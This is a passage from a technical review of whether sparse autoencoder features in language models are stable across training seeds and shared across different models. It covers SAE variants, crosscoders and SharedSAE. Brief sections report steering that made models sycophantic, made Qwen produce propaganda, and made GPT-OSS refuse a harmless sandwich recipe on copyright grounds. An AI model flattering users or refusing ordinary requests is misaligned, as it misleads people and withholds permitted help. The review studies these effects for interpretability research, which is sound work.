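A cosine similarity of 0.7 is far above chance in GPT-2's residual stream, which has 768 dimensions. The cosine similarity of two random directions there averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036. Ignoring the sign, the average is √(2/(πd)) for d dimensions, which gives 0.029 for 768 dimensions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) uses this formula as its baseline.

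A cosine of 0.7 is more than 19 standard deviations above chance. The probability that two random directions are that close is less than 1 in 10¹¹². The best match for a given direction among 16,384 random ones would typically have a cosine of only about 0.14.

This calculation assumes that the directions spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, and real features don't. If the features and the random directions all lay in a 20-dimensional subspace, a feature would have about three matches above 0.7 among 16,384 random directions. But SAE features spread over hundreds of dimensions, so chance can't explain many matches.

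Two features can match far better than chance and still point in quite different directions. At a cosine of 0.7, the angle between them is about 46 degrees, and only about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested what this cut-off means in practice by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. In GPT-2, features whose best match was below 0.7 tended to improve the smaller SAE's reconstruction, probably because they carried information it lacked. Features above 0.7 tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE already represented the same information and adding the feature counted it twice. The researchers used a cut-off of 0.4 for SAEs on another model, Gemma 2, so 0.7 isn't a universal boundary between same and different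 features.

### Ninety-six SAEs on GPT-2

Comparing two SAEs gives a percentage for the whole dictionary but doesn't show which features are reliable. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* addresses this with 96 TopK SAEs trained on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE has 16,384 features, and again only the SAE seed varied.

The study takes one SAE as the anchor and looks for each of its features in the other 95. A feature counts as reappearing in another SAE if any of that SAE's decoder directions has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own. The reappearance probability is the share of the 95 SAEs where the feature reappears, so a feature found in 76 of them has a probability of 0.8.

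The average probability was about 0.75. Roughly 52% of features were "stable" (a probability of at least 0.95), and roughly 10% were "unstable" (0.05 or less).

Typical descriptions of stable features include the phrase "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose, reflexive pronouns, and words related to peace, while unstable features tend to respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro" or contain "cran". The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 correctly distinguished stable from unstable features 88% of the time.

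Stable features also contribute more to the reconstruction. The study removed randomly chosen features from the reconstruction and measured how much of the variance in GPT-2's activations it still captured. It also fed the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Stable features are active on about 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on about 0.18%, so the study removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage on both measures.

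The four-to-one ratio more than makes up for unstable features being active less often, but it doesn't correct for differences in activation strength. Stable features more often have very high activations, which could account for part of the gap. The experiment also measures average effects over ordinary text, so a feature that matters only in rare contexts, such as legal citations, would hardly affect the result.

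### Different directions in the same subspace

When a feature doesn't reappear, the second SAE may have failed to capture something, or it may represent the same thing with different directions. Suppose that part of a layer's activity lies in a plane. One SAE covers the plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, since any vector in the plane is a non-negative combination of at most two of them. Another SAE uses directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees, which work just as well. Each direction in the first SAE is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the second, a cosine of 0.5. By the 0.7 rule, the SAEs have no features in common in this plane, although both cover all of it.

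Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* took the unstable features of one SAE, found the main directions of the subspace they span, and measured how well those directions accounted for the unstable features of a second SAE. They did almost as well as the main directions computed from the second SAE's own unstable features. A simple classifier trained to recognise one SAE's unstable features from their decoder directions also worked nearly as well on another SAE.

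The study reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where the true features were known. Eighty features pointed in varied directions, and 20 were crowded into one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds almost always recovered the 80, but the features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, even though the SAEs agreed on the plane itself much better than chance.

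GPT-2's shared subspace has far more dimensions than a plane. By one measure of effective dimension, the unstable features span about 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable ones. Two sets of features that each fill most of the available space will overlap substantially anyway. According to the study, its artificial example demonstrates a possible mechanism but does not prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

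If the mechanism is common, researchers could match the subspace when the individual features don't match, much as biologists compare broad classes of neurons when the finer types don't correspond. But a broad class of neurons is still a group of particular cells, while researchers can tell little from a 500-dimensional subspace about which properties of the input it represents.

### Why one figure is 30% and another 75%

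The average reappearance probability is also the share of features that an average pair of SAEs has in common, so the headline figures are comparable in principle:

| Network | Features per SAE | Vectors that must match | Share that match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder only | about 75% |

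The top and bottom rows differ in network, dictionary size and matching rule. Both studies got nearly the same result with one-to-one matching as with taking the nearest direction, so that choice matters little. Requiring the encoder vectors to match as well may matter more.

Differences in network and dictionary size can't fully explain the gap between the two studies' results. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* also tested SAEs with 32,768 features each on Pythia-160M, and 57% of the features were stable. Each stable feature reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs, so an average pair of SAEs must share at least 54% of their features, well above the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found. The remaining gap could come from the encoder requirement, or from one study using the residual stream and the other an MLP layer.

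Anyone who compares features across networks therefore also needs to measure, in the same way, how many reappear when the SAE is retrained on the same network. If 40% of the features in an SAE on Pythia-160M had a match in another network, and retraining the SAE on Pythia itself recovered only 42%, the two networks might have nearly everything in common. The 40% figure alone would not show that most of the features are peculiar to Pythia.

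### SAE type, size and training data

The way an SAE keeps most of its features inactive has a large effect on stability. These are the results for GPT-2 at layer 7, with 16,384 features in every case:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with a penalty on activity | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
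| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several values of k, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, below which the feature stays at zero. In this comparison, the SAE types that reconstruct the activations better are less stable. Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs with an activity penalty overlap more across training runs than TopK SAEs. They attribute the instability to the training objective, which has many solutions of similar quality, and suspect that TopK makes it worse because a tiny change in the input can abruptly switch a feature on or off.

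Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less between training runs, but this does not always happen. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features raised the share of unstable features from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, but lowered it from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2.

Longer training makes features more reproducible, up to a point. In GPT-2, the share of unstable features stopped falling at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2, the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's criterion rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction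 quality came close to the reference much earlier, so good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE's features have stabilized.

Ghosh and colleagues also show why dropping the cosine requirement is risky. With 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a partner for 67% of features, but only 2% were close matches. In one pair with moderate similarity, the feature in the small-data SAE responded to medical words, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

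Even these match rates may be too high. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the feature has the same number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely among thousands of features unless both SAEs had started from the same random weights. A shared start can make SAEs agree for reasons unrelated to the network. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection, had used the same random seed. They think an earlier success in matching features between layers with this collection probably depended on the shared seed.

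Ghosh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, SAEs trained on different amounts of it converge on the same features, provided that training finds the best solution and that this solution is unique apart from the order of the features. The second condition fails in the example of the plane, where two sets of directions do equally well and no amount of data would favour either.

### Are the stable features the real units?

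These results may mean that the stable features are the network's real units and the unstable ones are by-products of the method. The masking experiment and a control with networks that have learned nothing both support this interpretation.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomized weights. They had a language model describe the features and tested how well the descriptions predicted the features' activity. In many settings, especially with larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones.

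A random network still represents a given word consistently, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to that word, and such a feature is easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, the description scores fell nearly to chance. They also found that features in later layers of trained networks respond to a wider variety of tokens, while those in random networks still mostly respond to one or a few. They conclude that a good average description score doesn't show that an SAE has found learned features, but they don't claim that SAEs fail to find them.

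Stability distinguishes trained from untrained networks better than description scores do. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the share of stable features collapsed when SAEs were trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2, although many features still had descriptions that scored well. Stable features in the trained GPT-2 must therefore reflect something it learned, but that doesn't make each of them a basic unit of the network's computation.

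The other reading is that an SAE gives one useful decomposition of the activations among many. Leask and colleagues argue for this by examining how the features change with dictionary size. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

Smaller SAEs miss some features that larger ones learn. A GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure", but the closest features in an SAE with 768 features had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE also reconstructed activations much less well on text where this feature was active, so it was missing information.

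The features in larger SAEs are often not atomic, meaning that they can be split into simpler features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with one. Because training rewards SAEs for using few features at a time, it favours the nine combinations, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

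To look for such combinations in a real network, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE for GPT-2. The second SAE described each of the first one's 49,152 features as a combination of about four parts, drawn from a set of 2,304. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. The parts resembled the features of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features. The breakdown is approximate, accounting for 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

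Stability across seeds can't show that the first reading is right. Paulo and Belrose report that earlier work, including that of Leask and colleagues, used smaller SAEs with an activity penalty and found that more than 90% of features in GPT-2 recur between seeds. But Leask and colleagues also found that the features change when the dictionary grows. In the example of colours and shapes, every large SAE could learn the same nine combinations whatever its seed, even though those combinations aren't what the network uses.

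The two readings are partly compatible. Stable features reflect something the network has learned, but how finely they divide it depends on a number the researcher chose. Biologists face a similar choice when deciding how many clusters to make from RNA data, though they can check the result against a cell's shape and wiring.

### Does making SAEs more stable make them more accurate?

If instability comes from many solutions being equally good, constraints that rule out most of them should reduce it. Jedryszek and Crook added a small penalty on the size of the weights in TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M. Among features that remained in use, the share that recurred across three SAE seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

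But the penalty also eliminated about 90% of the features. In one setting, 1,699 of 16,384 features remained in use. About 35% of these were shared, which is roughly 600 features, compared with at most about 330 before, so the number of shared features rose much less than the percentage. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they didn't test whether an ordinary SAE of that size would do as well.

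They also tried steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the residual stream while the model generates text and checking whether the text changes as expected from the feature's description. With the penalty, the success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. But they could only test features that had a valid description. All 300 sampled features had one without the penalty, compared with 185 of 300 with it. If the other 115 had all failed, the rate with the penalty would have been 8%.

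Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, constrain the decoder directions instead. Each direction must be a weighted average of real activation vectors, which keeps it within the region the data occupy. In practice, they use weighted averages of 32,000 cluster centres and allow small deviations. On the image model DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between matched features in different runs rose from 0.54 for TopK SAEs to 0.93, with almost no loss in reconstruction. Some of this increase may come from the initialization. In the published pseudocode, each direction starts at one of the cluster centres in a fixed order, so runs that use the same centres start from the same dictionary.

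Fel and colleagues also tested whether the more stable features were more accurate. In one test, they compared the features with the directions that an image classifier's last layer uses to recognise each class. On the classifier ResNet, with the largest dictionaries, the average similarity rose from 0.31 to 0.62. This test may favour their method, because the method produces averages, and a class direction often lies close to the average activation for that class.

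The other test used collages of four objects drawn from a known set and measured how accurately a single feature's activity indicated whether a given object was present. With activations from DINOv2, accuracy was 81% for TopK SAEs and 94% for archetypal SAEs. Convex NMF, an older dictionary-learning method, was also very stable on DINOv2, with a stability score of 0.93, but its accuracy on the collages was only 76%, lower than that of the unstable TopK SAE. So the extra stability can't explain the archetypal SAE's higher accuracy, and its particular constraint must have suited the data.

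Archetypal SAEs may not suit all data. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that their reconstruction quality on text was not competitive. In the same study, giving more weight to errors in directions where the activations vary little reduced instability but made the reconstruction substantially worse.

Its more successful approach pooled features from SAEs trained with different seeds, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features with the highest reappearance probability and briefly trained the resulting SAE. The new SAE explained about as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. During this training, some features drifted towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction and aren't just noise.

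Pooling seems the most trustworthy of these methods, because it keeps the features that separate runs share without forcing the runs to agree. Using the same SAE seed every time would produce perfect agreement but teach a researcher nothing about the network. But pooling removes only features that arise by chance in individual runs. If every SAE merges colour and shape because the training objective rewards it, the pooled dictionary will contain the same merged features. The pooled SAEs also all had the same number of features. A stricter test would keep only features that reappear across SAE seeds, dictionary sizes and SAE types, so that the researcher's settings have less influence on which features count as real.

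## Do features match across different models?

The cosine similarity of decoder directions is misleading across networks because each network has its own coordinates. Researchers can't calculate it between models of different widths, because a dot product requires two vectors with the same number of coordinates. For example, the residual stream has 512 coordinates in the language model Pythia-70M and 768 in Pythia-160M.

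Comparing when features are active on the same text avoids this problem, but it is harder if the models have different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. One tokenizer may keep "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9", so it is unclear which activations to compare.

To get around these obstacles, researchers can either train a separate SAE on each model and match the features afterwards, or train one dictionary for several models at once, so that a feature has the same index in all of them.

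### Matching after training

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which uses the same tokenizer and was trained on the same text. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each layer (12 in Pythia, 24 in Mamba). They ran a million tokens of web text through both models and, for each Pythia feature, searched all the Mamba layers for the feature whose activity correlated most highly with it.

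The average correlation between a Pythia feature and its best match in Mamba was 0.74, and more than 30% of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95. Single units compared in the same way showed almost no similarity. Features also tended to match at corresponding depths, so a feature halfway through Pythia usually had its match about halfway through Mamba.

Wang and colleagues repeated the search with a second Pythia, trained from another network seed, and got 0.76. With new SAEs on the original Pythia, they got 0.81. Most of the shortfall from a perfect 1 was therefore already there when only the SAE changed, and the change of architecture cost very little. (The comparison slightly favours Mamba, which has twice as many layers and so offered twice as many candidate partners.)

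The best-matched features were mostly simple ones that respond to a particular word, prefix, digit or punctuation mark. Features for more complex themes usually correlated between 0.3 and 0.8, perhaps because two features for the same theme can respond most strongly to different examples of it. The high average is less impressive because the best matches are mostly simple features. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on randomised networks also contain features for single tokens, so two such features can match even if neither model has learned anything.

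Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared pairs of transformers that share a tokenizer. These included Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, two generations of Google's Gemma, and two versions of Meta's Llama. They also began by giving each feature its most correlated partner, but then discarded a pair if:

- the features responded most strongly to punctuation, spaces or padding,
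- their five strongest tokens had no word in common, or
- several features had the same partner.

Filtering typically left about 20% of the pairs (roughly 10% to 30%), but only 7% for the two Llamas. The percentage depends heavily on the filters, so it isn't an estimate of how much the models share.

After matching features by their activity, Lan and colleagues tested whether the matched features also have similar relations to one another in the two models. If the directions for "king" and "queen" are close together in one dictionary, for example, they should be close together in the other. The researchers applied SVCCA, which ignores differences in rotation, to the two lists of decoder directions, with one row per matched pair. Between middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the features at random. A second score, based on the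 distances between directions, was only 0.195, though chance was below 0.001.

This avoids much of the circularity of matching by activity, because the decoder directions were not used in the matching and could have failed to match. However, it applies only to the pairs left after filtering, and removing the punctuation pairs had raised the scores considerably.

Lan and colleagues also compared a trained Pythia-70M with a randomised copy. The scores were very low, and only 1% of the pairs survived. This result is less decisive than it sounds because they had trained these SAEs on little data, and only 2% to 4% of pairs survived with similar SAEs even when both models were trained.

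### Models with less in common

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) later found much weaker matches between models from different families. In *SharedSAE*, they trained separate SAEs on four language models with different developers, training data and tokenizers. They matched each feature to the most correlated feature in another model's SAE. They also matched features between two SAEs trained on the same model, Qwen3, with different seeds.

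| What differs | Wang and colleagues (mean) | Ognev and colleagues (median) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the SAE's seed | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| The network's seed as well | 0.76 | not tested |
| The whole model | 0.74 | 0.45 |

The two experiments nearly agree on matches within the same network but not on matches between different networks. The simplest explanation is that Pythia and Mamba shared a tokenizer and training text, which may matter more than whether a model has attention. Wang and colleagues also looked for partners in every layer, while Ognev and colleagues used only one layer per model, about 85% of the way through. This narrower search would have counted a feature as a poor match if its true partner was in an earlier layer.

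The training objective may matter too. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) compared SAE features in four diffusion language models, which fill in all the positions of a text over many steps. Two models with the same architecture and data but different objectives had an average similarity of 0.08. Two with the same kind of objective but different architectures, one 56 times larger than the other, had an average similarity of 0.23. However, only one pair isolates the objective, and both figures are low.

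### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that describes two or more models with one list of features. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and the published applications at first compared a model with its own fine-tuned copy. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used it to compare models with different architectures. For two models A and B, it works as follows:

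1. Both models process the same text. If their tokenizers differ, an alignment program extends the stretch of tokens in each model until both stretches spell the same text, and pairs the activations there.
2. Each model has its own encoder, which turns its activation vector into a list with one number per feature. The crosscoder averages the two lists.
3. It keeps the largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, which gives one shared list of strengths, f.
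4. Each model has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activations from f. For model A the reconstruction is the sum of fᵢdᵢᴬ over all features i, and for model B it is the sum of fᵢdᵢᴮ.

Training minimises the two reconstruction errors together and gives each feature one direction in A and another in B. Matching the feature across models doesn't require comparing these directions, which may have different numbers of dimensions. Their lengths show how much the feature contributes to each model. Researchers use the ratio ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖), which is 0.5 for a feature that contributes equally to both and close to 1 for a feature that belongs almost entirely to A.

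A crosscoder has a built-in bias towards shared features. Its dictionary has limited room, and an entry that helps reconstruct both models reduces the error more than an entry that helps with only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken confirmed this with artificial data containing 2,048 known concepts, about 5% of which occurred in only one of two simulated models. The crosscoders consistently learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones.

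To counter the bias, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved some entries for each model. An entry reserved for A has no direction in B, so it can't help reconstruct B's activations. On the artificial data, this version recovered more of the exclusive concepts but also wrongly labelled more features as exclusive.

### From Llama to Qwen

Jiralerspong and Bricken then trained such a crosscoder on 100 million aligned positions from the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The crosscoder had 131,072 features, 5% of them exclusive.

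They first tested whether the shared features line up by moving a steering vector from one model to the other. Without using an SAE, they found a direction in Llama that makes it sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users and agrees with them too readily. Its cosine similarity with the crosscoder's Llama directions was at most 0.38, so it did not simply duplicate one of the crosscoder's features.

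To translate the vector, they picked the shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it. They then averaged the same features' Qwen directions, weighted by those similarities. If there were only two such features, with similarities of 0.38 and 0.19, the translated vector would be two thirds of the first feature's Qwen direction plus one third of the second's. When they added the translated vector to Qwen's activations, Qwen became sycophantic in much the same way as Llama had.

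A crosscoder that had paired features arbitrarily would not produce this result. But the translated vector is an average, so it could work even if some of the pairs were wrong. The evidence also comes mostly from reading the replies and judging them similar.

One feature exclusive to Qwen controls alignment with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced something like propaganda when Jiralerspong and Bricken strengthened the feature and a more truthful answer when they weakened it. They also found a feature for American exceptionalism that was exclusive to Llama. In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, they found a feature in GPT-OSS for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich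 on copyright grounds.

To check exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, they trained a linear map directly from one model's activations to the other's. They used it to translate a feature's direction into the other model, steered both models, and had a language model judge how similar the effects were. The main political features and the copyright feature all got the highest exclusivity score, which means that the translated direction did not produce the same effect in the other model.

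These features are the best examples, not typical ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the features in the exclusive entries don't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. When they trained three crosscoders with different seeds, the Communist Party feature appeared in all three, but the American exceptionalism feature in only two. They found a similar Communist Party feature in the DeepSeek model, but that model was made by further training a Qwen model and may have inherited the feature from it.

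The researchers also point out that when a feature is exclusive to one model, the other model may still have the concept but represent it differently. Llama may well encode the Communist Party's positions without having a single direction that corresponds to Qwen's. The 5% figure doesn't measure how much the models differ, because the researchers chose it before training.

### A dictionary that each model can use alone

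An ordinary crosscoder needs activations from all its models to determine which features are active. This is inconvenient for anyone who wants to study one model, and it makes agreement between the models hard to test, since the crosscoder doesn't produce a separate list of active features for each model.

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem for image models. At each training step, one randomly chosen model's encoder produces a list of feature strengths, and every model's decoder is trained to rebuild that model's activations from the list. Each encoder therefore learns to produce a usable list by itself, so a researcher can later run any one of the models without the others.

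Ognev and colleagues developed SharedSAE for language models. They trained it on Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, using four million aligned positions from educational web pages. The method has four steps:

1. Align the text across all four tokenizers, as for a crosscoder. This is usually easy, and in 93% of cases each model has a single token for the same piece of text.
2. Pass each model's activation vector through its own encoder to get a list of 32,768 feature strengths.
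3. Choose 128 features. Half the time, all the models contribute to the choice. The method divides each model's list by its length, adds the lists together and keeps the 128 largest entries. The other half of the time, one randomly chosen model's list determines the choice.
4. Rebuild each model's activations from its own strengths for the chosen features. Then also rebuild them from each of the other models' strengths, after adjusting the overall scale.

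The division in step 3 matters because activations are far larger in some models than in others. Suppose model A has strengths (8, 6, 0) for three features, model B has (0, 300, 400), and only one feature can be selected. Adding the lists gives (8, 306, 400), so the third feature is selected because of B alone. Dividing each list by its length, 10 for A and 500 for B, gives (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The sum is then (0.8, 1.2, 0.8), and the second feature, which is fairly strong in both models, is selected. Without this step, Gemma accounted for 93% of the total in an early version of SharedSAE.

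Sharing a dictionary reduced reconstruction quality surprisingly little. When features were selected separately for each model, SharedSAE explained 80.3% of the variance in the activations on average, 96.6% as much as the 83.1% explained by a dedicated SAE for each model. SharedSAE's dictionary was also no larger than that of each dedicated SAE. If the four models had mostly different features, a shared dictionary would have needed up to four times as many, and one this size should have produced much worse reconstructions.

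The selection test also gives the fairest measure of agreement. When all the models help to choose the features, they are bound to be active together. So Ognev and colleagues let each model choose its own 128 features and then computed, for each feature, the correlation of its strength between models:

| Method | Features chosen jointly | Each model alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SharedSAE | 0.90 | 0.79 |
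| SPARC | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Universal SAE | not applicable | 0.00 |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | not applicable | 0.43 |

SharedSAE's median correlation across features is 1.8 times that of separate SAEs matched afterwards. For an average token, 59 of the 128 features selected independently for each model were the same in all four models, compared with about three expected by chance.

*SPARC* describes an earlier method for a shared dictionary, designed for image models and models that combine images with text. Its result shows how misleading the joint figure can be, although the median of zero overstates the disagreement. About 7,600 of SPARC's features are often active and agree well, but the median is zero because rare features far outnumber them. Ognev and colleagues also had to adapt both older methods to language models, so these scores may not reflect how well the methods work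 on images.

### Is the sharing imposed?

The main objection to all these methods is that joint training rewards agreement between models. SharedSAE's training penalises a feature if its strength in Qwen doesn't help reconstruct Llama's activations, so we should expect its strengths in the two models to be correlated.

Joint training could mislead in two ways. It might create false matches by giving the same number to unrelated features in different models. It might also find true matches between directions that wouldn't be chosen to describe either model on its own, by pushing each model's description towards directions that have counterparts in the other. The controls are much better at ruling out the first problem than the second.

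The selection test is the first of these controls. In another, Ognev and colleagues shuffled the pairings among features that are about equally active, and the correlations dropped to about zero. They also tested the dictionary on Wikipedia, which they hadn't used in training, and the median correlation was still 0.72, so the dictionary is unlikely to have merely fitted coincidences in its training text. But Wikipedia is ordinary English prose, and all four models probably learned from similar text.

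Each of 90 features was given four labels, one written separately from each model's strongest examples. The labels were compared only afterwards, and for 88 features all four named the same concept. This supports the match for those features, but most of the candidates had been picked partly for their high correlation between models, so the figure can't be generalised to the whole dictionary.

A more direct test comes from an earlier version of the experiment, in which Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE without the penalty for failing to reconstruct other models. The median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70, so most of the agreement survived. However, one model's feature strengths explained only 4% of the variance in another's activations, down from 60%. Training also still selected features jointly across the models, so some pressure to agree remained.

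Another test used three artificial models created from 512 known concepts. A single dictionary shared by all three recovered the concepts as well as separate SAEs did. This shows that sharing a dictionary does no harm when the models have the same concepts, but it is uncertain whether real models do.

Evidence that doesn't depend on selecting features is weaker. Like Lan and colleagues, Ognev and colleagues compared the decoder directions of the shared features across models. The SVCCA score was 0.34, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs, which is above chance but much less impressive than the correlations.

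None of this shows that the shared directions describe the models better than other directions would. As described earlier, two SAEs can cover the same plane equally well with different sets of three directions. If two models each had such a plane, separate SAEs might find no matching features in it. Joint training would describe both models with the same three directions, and every control above could succeed because each direction would carry the same information in both models. But those three directions would be a product of the training, and another set would have worked just as well.

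The same ambiguity affects the comparison with separate SAEs. Their low correlation of 0.43 is partly due to SAE training, since even two SAEs on the same model reach only 0.77. SharedSAE may be finding common features that separate training misses, or it may be making the same arbitrary choices for every model. Both are probably true to some extent, but the correlation doesn't measure how much each contributes.

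Joint training can also hide real differences. After checking the raw encoder responses of apparently exclusive features, Ognev and colleagues found only 24 features, 0.07% of the dictionary, that responded in just one model. This count may understate how much the four models differ, because SharedSAE could omit a rarely active feature and still explain almost as much variance. Jiralerspong and Bricken's standard crosscoder found only one broad Communist Party feature in Qwen, while the version with reserved entries found several more specific ones, as well as an American exceptionalism feature in Llama.

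### Attaching new models to a fixed dictionary

After training the dictionary, Ognev and colleagues froze it and attached new models, training only an encoder and a decoder for each. Half the time, the original models jointly determined which features should be active, and the rest of the time the new model's own activations did.

They tested this by training on three of the four models and attaching the fourth. On average, the attached model's reconstructions explained 98% as much variance as a dedicated SAE's, and its features correlated with those of the other models as well as if it had been included from the start. The method also worked for Hunyuan-1.8B, from another developer, and for Qwen3.5-2B, in which most layers use a different form of attention. The new model had to select features during training. Without this, Qwen3.5 on its own reached only 43% of the dedicated SAE's explained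 variance.

These results answer part of the objection about imposed sharing, because the new model had no influence on what the features are. Its encoder only computes a weighted sum of the activations for each feature and sets negative results to zero, so it can't add a property that the activations don't already carry in an accessible form. But a network can carry information without representing it as a distinct feature. Attaching a randomised network would be a useful further control, because such a network also carries a good deal of information about the words it receives.

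A frozen dictionary is similar to a reference taxonomy in biology. Biologists can assign cells from a newly studied species to established cell types and reuse what others have learned about each type. Similarly, an interpretability researcher could label a feature once and look it up in every model later attached to the dictionary. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of this idea that maps a new model onto an already labelled set of features without training a new SAE. When Ognev and colleagues tried a simple linear mapping of this kind on Gemma, it explained only 69% as much variance as a dedicated SAE, compared with 98% for a newly trained encoder and decoder.

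Only 17% of the shared features that Ognev and colleagues sampled had a label that clearly identified the feature in at least one model. Those labels usually worked in the other models too, with an average clarity of 0.85 out of 1. The dedicated SAEs did no better on coverage, so the problem isn't specific to shared dictionaries.

A taxonomy can also force new specimens into old categories. Researchers could check for this with the deletion test that Tarashansky and colleagues used on cell types. They would delete a feature from the dictionary before attaching a new model, then see whether a neighbouring feature replaces it as the match. If the replacement also has a high correlation, a good match to the dictionary would be poor evidence that the new model has that particular feature.

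Biologists also revise their taxonomies, as Schlegel and colleagues did with the fly's cell types. A frozen dictionary can't be revised this way, because its labels stay valid only as long as its features don't change. Starting with four models instead of one should help, but the result may still depend on the SAE's seed. Ognev and colleagues trained three dictionaries from different seeds, and all three reconstructed the activations almost equally well. SAEs can reach similar reconstruction quality with quite different features, so two laboratories could each build a good reference dictionary and still be unable to use each other's labels.

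## Do matched features do the same job?

SharedSAE's features are active on much the same text in four language models, but that doesn't show that they affect the models' outputs in the same way. The fifth test for a substitute depends on whether they do. For knowledge of a feature to carry over from one network to another, the matched features should have similar effects, since a feature's effect is usually what researchers most want to know. Biologists can't assume that even homologous neurons do the same job, because they may have different roles in two sea slug species.

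A feature affects the output in three steps. The input activates the feature, the feature adds its direction to the layer's activations, and the later layers respond. Matching by activity checks the first step and matching by decoder direction checks the second, but neither checks how the later layers respond.

### Identical activations, opposite outputs

The three-unit network described earlier had outgoing weights of 2, −1 and 3, and its output for the input (2, 1) was 12. Suppose a second network has the same incoming weights but outgoing weights of −2, 1 and −3. Its units have the same activations as the first network's units for every input, so each has a perfect match. But the second network's output is always the negative of the first's, so for (2, 1) it is −12.

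In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) found that two-layer linear networks can have similar representations without similar functions, and vice versa. But networks that have to tolerate noise in their weights must use representations specific to their task. If trained networks are robust to such noise, similar representations are better evidence of shared function than the example suggests.

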